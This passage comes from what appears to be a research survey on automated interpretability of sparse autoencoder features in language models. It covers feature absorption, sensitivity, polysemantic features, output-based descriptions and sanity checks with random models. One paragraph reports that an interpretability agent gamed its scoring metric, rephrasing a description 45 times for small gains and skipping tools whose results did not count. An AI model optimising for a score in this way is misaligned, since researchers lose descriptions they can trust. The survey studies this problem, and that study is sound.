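With a = b = 1, λ = 0.2 and 900 other directions, the cue's entry falls only from 1 to 0.9, but less than 0.3% of the varying part remains. This simplified model shows how a sparse autoencoder could favor cues, but it doesn't show how often real ones do.

The counterexamples are good evidence against the claim that these features respond only to reasoning. They are weaker evidence about what the features usually respond to, because a determined search may find a few exceptions to almost any description. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning would show how much weight to give three counterexamples. The results also concern single features, and Ma and colleagues note that a model could represent reasoning across many features.

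### Which tests can separate the hypotheses

Under the halving rule, the best text to test next is the one that splits the remaining descriptions' predictions most evenly. SAGE, InterpAgent and DAFI instead write most of their tests for one description at a time. SAGE's four hypotheses come from the same ten texts, so a sentence written to fit one of them will often fit the others too. If that sentence activates the feature, GPT-5 may accept the hypothesis even though the result was just as likely under the other three.

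Controls and near misses are more useful. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" helped determine whether a feature responded to code or to a word, because the two hypotheses predicted different results. Near misses for a narrow description often fit a broader one, so DAFI's boundary texts can distinguish between the two descriptions even though the agent doesn't choose them for that purpose.

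A small change would bring these systems closer to the theory. Before running a text, the agent could apply every current hypothesis to it and keep the text only if the predictions differ. InterpAgent could also reuse its results by scoring every version of a description on all the texts it has already run. Five versions with 24 texts each produce 120 texts with known activations. Two descriptions with nearly the same wording would then be scored on the same texts, unlike the two French ones.

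| System | Source of tests | Response to a failed test | Writer of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | texts written to fit each hypothesis, plus some controls | refine or reject the hypothesis, or write another test | GPT-5, which also writes the hypotheses |
| InterpAgent | 12 activating texts and 12 controls for each version | revise according to the weakest measures | by default, the model that writes the descriptions |
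| DAFI | texts inside and just outside the description | narrow it, add exclusions or write new tests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also writes the descriptions |
| SAEExplainer | texts written from several descriptions | train the explainer to avoid the weaker description | a separate model |
| Search for reasoning features | inserted tokens, then written counterexamples | try again, for up to ten rounds | software, then Gemini 3 Pro |

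When a model tests its own descriptions, software measures the activations, so the model can't invent them. But the model chooses the texts, and its tests may miss the same possibility that its description missed. For example, a model that describes a feature as responding to Italian may not test the English word "the".

The problem is greater when the same model also judges the results. GPT-5 decides which of its own hypotheses to accept, and InterpAgent's model supplies the ratings for four of the seven measures by default. Gemini 3 Pro writes the counterexamples to reasoning features and makes the final judgment on each feature, although the activation limits for counterexamples are fixed.

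A second model can check for this kind of bias. *From Input to Output* had GPT-5.6 Sol redo DeepSeek's judgments about how features affect the model's output, and the two agreed on 87.1% of the decisions to pass or fail a description. The check did not cover the Input score, for which GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to write new activating texts and near misses.

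## Features that no short description fits

Testing and revising can produce a good description only if the description language contains one, and for many real features it may not. A feature can follow a familiar rule with hundreds of exceptions, or respond to several unrelated patterns at different strengths.

### Rules with exceptions

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for SAE features that identify the first letter of a word, because anyone can check the right answer. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found that feature 6510 activates on most tokens that start with S, detecting them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word.

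On that word, feature 1085 supplies the information about the first letter instead. It activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. The direction it adds to the model's internal state includes a small component for "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the one in feature 6510. But feature 1085 is about five times as strong on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the answer S fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. After they removed the S component from feature 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. They call this "feature absorption".

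Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty in SAE training. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The internal state on "short" contains p + c. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each direction, both must be active, and their values add up to 2. If the "short" feature has the direction (p + c)/√2 instead, it can produce the same state alone with a value of √2, about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the state perfectly, but training favors the second because its sparsity penalty is lower. In that solution, the S feature must be zero on "short".

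Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of setup. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's entry for the broader feature stopped activating wherever both were present.

Feature 6510 responds to tokens that start with S, with "short" among the exceptions. An F1 score of 0.81 requires recall of at least 68%, so the feature could miss up to 32% of the tokens that start with S.

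A hypothetical example shows how long the list of exceptions could get. Suppose that 2,500 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary start with S, and that the feature activates on all but 800 of them. Specifying an arbitrary set of 1,700 tokens out of 50,000 takes about 10,700 bits. With the rule "starts with S", we only need to specify the 800 exceptions among 2,500 tokens, which takes about 2,260 bits. The rule is well worth stating because it removes almost four fifths of the length. But nobody would read a description with 800 exceptions, and if the exceptions have no pattern of their own, the list probably can't be made much shorter.

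A practical description therefore has to leave out most exceptions. Naming an exception adds a word to the description and removes errors in proportion to how often that exception occurs, so only frequent ones are worth naming. If the unnamed exceptions make up more than half of the tokens that start with S in ordinary text, "never activates" makes fewer errors than "starts with S", and the rule is useless for predicting whether the feature activates.

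A different description language could shorten the list of exceptions. Friedman and colleagues' rules for attention features can refer to other features, and such a rule could exclude any text on which an absorbing feature is active. Software could look for absorbing features by checking which directions in the dictionary contain the S component. But an explainer that sees only activating texts has no direct evidence of the exceptions, whatever description language it uses.

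Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where the main feature is at zero and a single other feature clearly takes its place. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because another feature can represent the specific word that starts with S.

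*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar case from Gemma-2-9b. One feature activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The descriptions looked accurate until an expert compared the two features side by side. Three experts each searched a dictionary of 16,384 features for such arbitrary splits, with software extending their judgments to features they hadn't inspected. They found 57, 18 and 42 features, in each case less than 0.4% of the dictionary. The search could have missed many cases, because by default it compared only features with fairly similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.4), and an absorbing feature may share only a small component with the one it replaces.

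### Features that miss texts like their own examples

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. A feature with low sensitivity often fails to activate on texts similar to its activating examples. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using descriptions, so that a bad description couldn't make a feature look unreliable. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating examples and wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a machine-written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some descriptions were too general.

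Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most did well on sensitivity, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity was estimated from only ten texts, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, but chance can't explain the 23. The 82 are only 6% of the features examined, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as evidence that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

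Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Any description that a person would naturally write from the examples would therefore cover most of the failed texts too. An exact rule could still exist, such as one that depends on the particular tokens before the activating one, but the judges didn't notice it.

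Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. These averages probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The exclusions removed 51% of the sample in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

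### Several patterns in one feature

A polysemantic feature needs a description with several parts joined by OR. For example, a feature might respond to "can't", chess moves and Italian street names. Each part can be short and exact, but the whole description grows with every new pattern. Han and colleagues note that methods which write a description in one pass often fail to account for features like this.

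Some patterns may not appear in the examples. If a pattern accounts for a share s of a feature's activating texts, the probability that none of n random activating texts contains it is (1 − s)ⁿ. With the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues used, that probability is 13% for a pattern that accounts for 5% of the texts and 67% for one that accounts for 1%.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the meanings of individual neurons in three language models. A language model first lists every plausible cue in the texts that strongly activate a neuron, then splits the list into single conditions. Software groups conditions with similar meanings, and a language model revises each group's description using the neuron's activations. The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen3-4b.

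These counts depend on the method. An explainer that has to list every plausible cue will list some that don't matter, and a stricter grouping would produce more meanings. After revision, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so even separate descriptions leave much of the neurons' behavior unexplained. SAE features should have fewer meanings than neurons, because SAEs are designed to separate them.

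With enough parts, a description that uses OR can fit any set of examples, just as a union of strings can. Testing on held-out texts separates the parts that capture real patterns from those that only memorize the example they came from. A part belongs in the description if it covers new activating texts.

### Graded activation

A yes-or-no rule ignores how strongly a feature responds. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most strongly:

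| Images with the strongest activations | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the 15 images that activate a neuron most has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total effect. One of the older methods that Oikarinen and Weng examined bases its descriptions on only these 15. Such a description can fit all of them and still leave out most of what the neuron does. For example, one neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

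The calculation adds up the size of each change regardless of direction, so many tiny changes that don't affect the network's answer can make weak activations look important. The percentages also can't be applied directly to SAE features, because these features are zero on most tokens, and setting a feature to zero where it is already zero changes nothing.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

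s(x) = w₁·P(c₁|x) + w₂·P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, and each weight shows how strongly the neuron responds to that concept. One description begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". The method chooses up to ten concepts and fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the images, not only those that activate it most. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons' activations with values predicted from descriptions, these sums scored more than three times as high as descriptions from earlier methods.

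A weighted sum can also describe a feature whose correct yes-or-no rule depends on the threshold. The feature in the earlier example has the value 10 on "can't" and 4 on other contractions in "n't". The sum "10 for can't, 4 for other contractions in n't" is correct at every threshold and still short enough to read.

### What a feature promotes

A feature also affects what the model writes next, and this effect can differ in meaning from the texts that activate it. *From Input to Output* compares the two for features of Gemma-2-2B. Its agent, DAFI, described the texts that activate each feature, then changed the feature's value and recorded which next tokens became more likely. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 features. A language model and the researchers then compared the two descriptions:

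| Relation | Share of the 215 features | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The concept a feature responds to differed from the concept it promotes for 70.7% of the features, though this figure depends on how strict the comparison is. The study counts a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight" as a change of concept, but someone else might say that both are about trucking.

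"Tourism" can be an accurate rule for when a feature activates even though it leaves out the destinations that the feature promotes, so the 70.7% isn't a failure rate for descriptions of activating texts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions on both inputs and outputs, and combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results.

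Some features may have a short description only in terms of output. A feature that prepares the model to write a word such as "application" could activate in job advertisements, software manuals and university brochures. A description of its inputs would be a long list of alternatives, while "the next word is probably about applications" covers them all. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. For one of them, a human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a token related to applications. This description scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input patterns.

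### Human experts against automated methods

That case comes from a larger comparison. After finding that 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions failed their criteria, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to correct such failures. It could write test texts, look at weaker activations, and change a feature's value to see what the model wrote. They compared its descriptions of 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human experts, who ran their own tests on Neuronpedia:

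| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score compares numerical representations of the description and the texts to measure how much closer in meaning the description is to activating texts than to other texts. It does not require a language model to apply the description.

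Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores. If a feature has no clean rule, neither an agent nor an expert can find one, so all methods score about the same. But they also think that the scores penalize exact descriptions, because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, handles qualifications poorly. They judge the experts' descriptions the best of the three by their own criteria, which include edge cases and effects on output.

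The experts' low scores come mostly from the scorer, as the "so far" feature shows. The experts' description added "thus far" and "to date" to Delphi's, and it scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's scored 97.5%. The longer description covers every text that the shorter one covers, so a careful reader could do much worse with it only if many of the non-activating test texts contained "thus far" or "to date". That is very unlikely in a random sample, so most of the drop must come from how the scorer applied the longer description.

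On another feature, the experts' description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A feature without any pattern would score near 50% on a balanced test, since the description wouldn't help. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scorer applied the description the wrong way round, or that the description was badly wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description was accurate when they tested it by hand.

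The embedding scores fit the same explanation. The experts trail Delphi by 27 points on detection and 20 on fuzzing, but by less than two on the embedding score, the only measure that doesn't depend on a language model applying the description. This is weaker evidence, because the embedding score may be too crude to reflect errors in a description.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by how much of their total activation comes from a single token. The five most concentrated features should have the simplest rules, so a lack of clean rules can't explain why the experts averaged only 70.0% on them, compared with 89.5% for Delphi and 91.6% for the agent.

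The lack of a short description could explain why scores fall as a feature's activations spread over more tokens. For the five least concentrated features, Delphi averaged 76.2%, the agent 74.2% and the experts 59.5%. All three did worse than on the concentrated features, as we would expect if diffuse features have messier rules. But a rule about meaning is also harder for a scorer to apply than a rule about one token, so the lower scores don't prove that no short rule exists.

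The agent adapted to the scores. For one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times in a row to try to gain two points. It rarely used its tool for studying a feature's effect on the model's output, because those effects don't count toward the detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried drifted toward gaming the scores.

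### Whether the difficult features have a rule

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports a 7.7% gain on hard-to-interpret features, which is the main evidence that some of them have a rule that a single attempt misses. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could also test and revise its hypotheses, but it did no better than Delphi on the five most diffuse features. Five features are too few to contradict the 7.7% gain, but even with a gain of that size, many features could still resist both methods.

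The experts who used DECODE attributed failures to the features more often than to the descriptions. They judged by hand whether the descriptions had missed a visible pattern or the activating texts had no coherent pattern. Excluding arbitrary splits, they chose "no coherent pattern" in 61 of 81 judgments. After software extended each expert's judgments to the whole dictionary, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained.

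The experts spent only about a minute on each feature and saw a limited set of activating texts, which is too little time to establish that no rule exists. They could easily have missed a rule about conceptual parallelism, like the one Multi-shot AutoInterp found. The percentages for the whole dictionary are less reliable than the hand judgments. Kim and colleagues compared both with a reference set that one of them had labeled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the hand judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the judgments extended to the whole dictionary scored 0.23 to 0.29.

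The same study shows that scores can also be too high. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by automated scores alone, 58% of the features with no coherent pattern in the reference set counted as well explained. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the scores penalized detailed descriptions. Both errors can occur together because a vague description may be enough to separate activating texts from random ones, and a scorer can apply it without interpreting any qualifications.

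### Good scores from random components

A high score alone does not show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, because SAEs trained on language models with random weights can get similar scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token got a new random input every time it appeared.

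In a random network, the same token still produces the same input wherever it appears, so a feature can respond to one particular word. Most features from the random models were of this kind, while features from the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature in an untrained network could therefore be described exactly as "the word can't". The high score would be correct, because it measures how well the description fits the feature, not whether training produced the feature or whether the model uses it.

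Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. The version that performed most like an ordinary SAE started with random feature directions that could move only a limited distance during training. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per feature. Average accuracy was 0.87 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

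This baseline is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The part of the SAE that determines when a feature activates was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The scores can therefore be used to distinguish trained activation patterns from random ones, but they are a poor measure of whether the directions are meaningful.

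Small differences between SAEs are also hard to trust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran a standard set of SAE benchmarks with new random seeds and found more noise than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues ran their interpretability comparison only once, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 could be larger or smaller in another run.

A good detection score shows that a language model can use the description to separate the feature's activating texts from mostly unrelated ones. "Starts with S" could score well for feature 6510 even though the feature stays at zero on "short", because a random sample of non-activating texts may contain few such exceptions. Testing the description on a list of common S words would reveal them.
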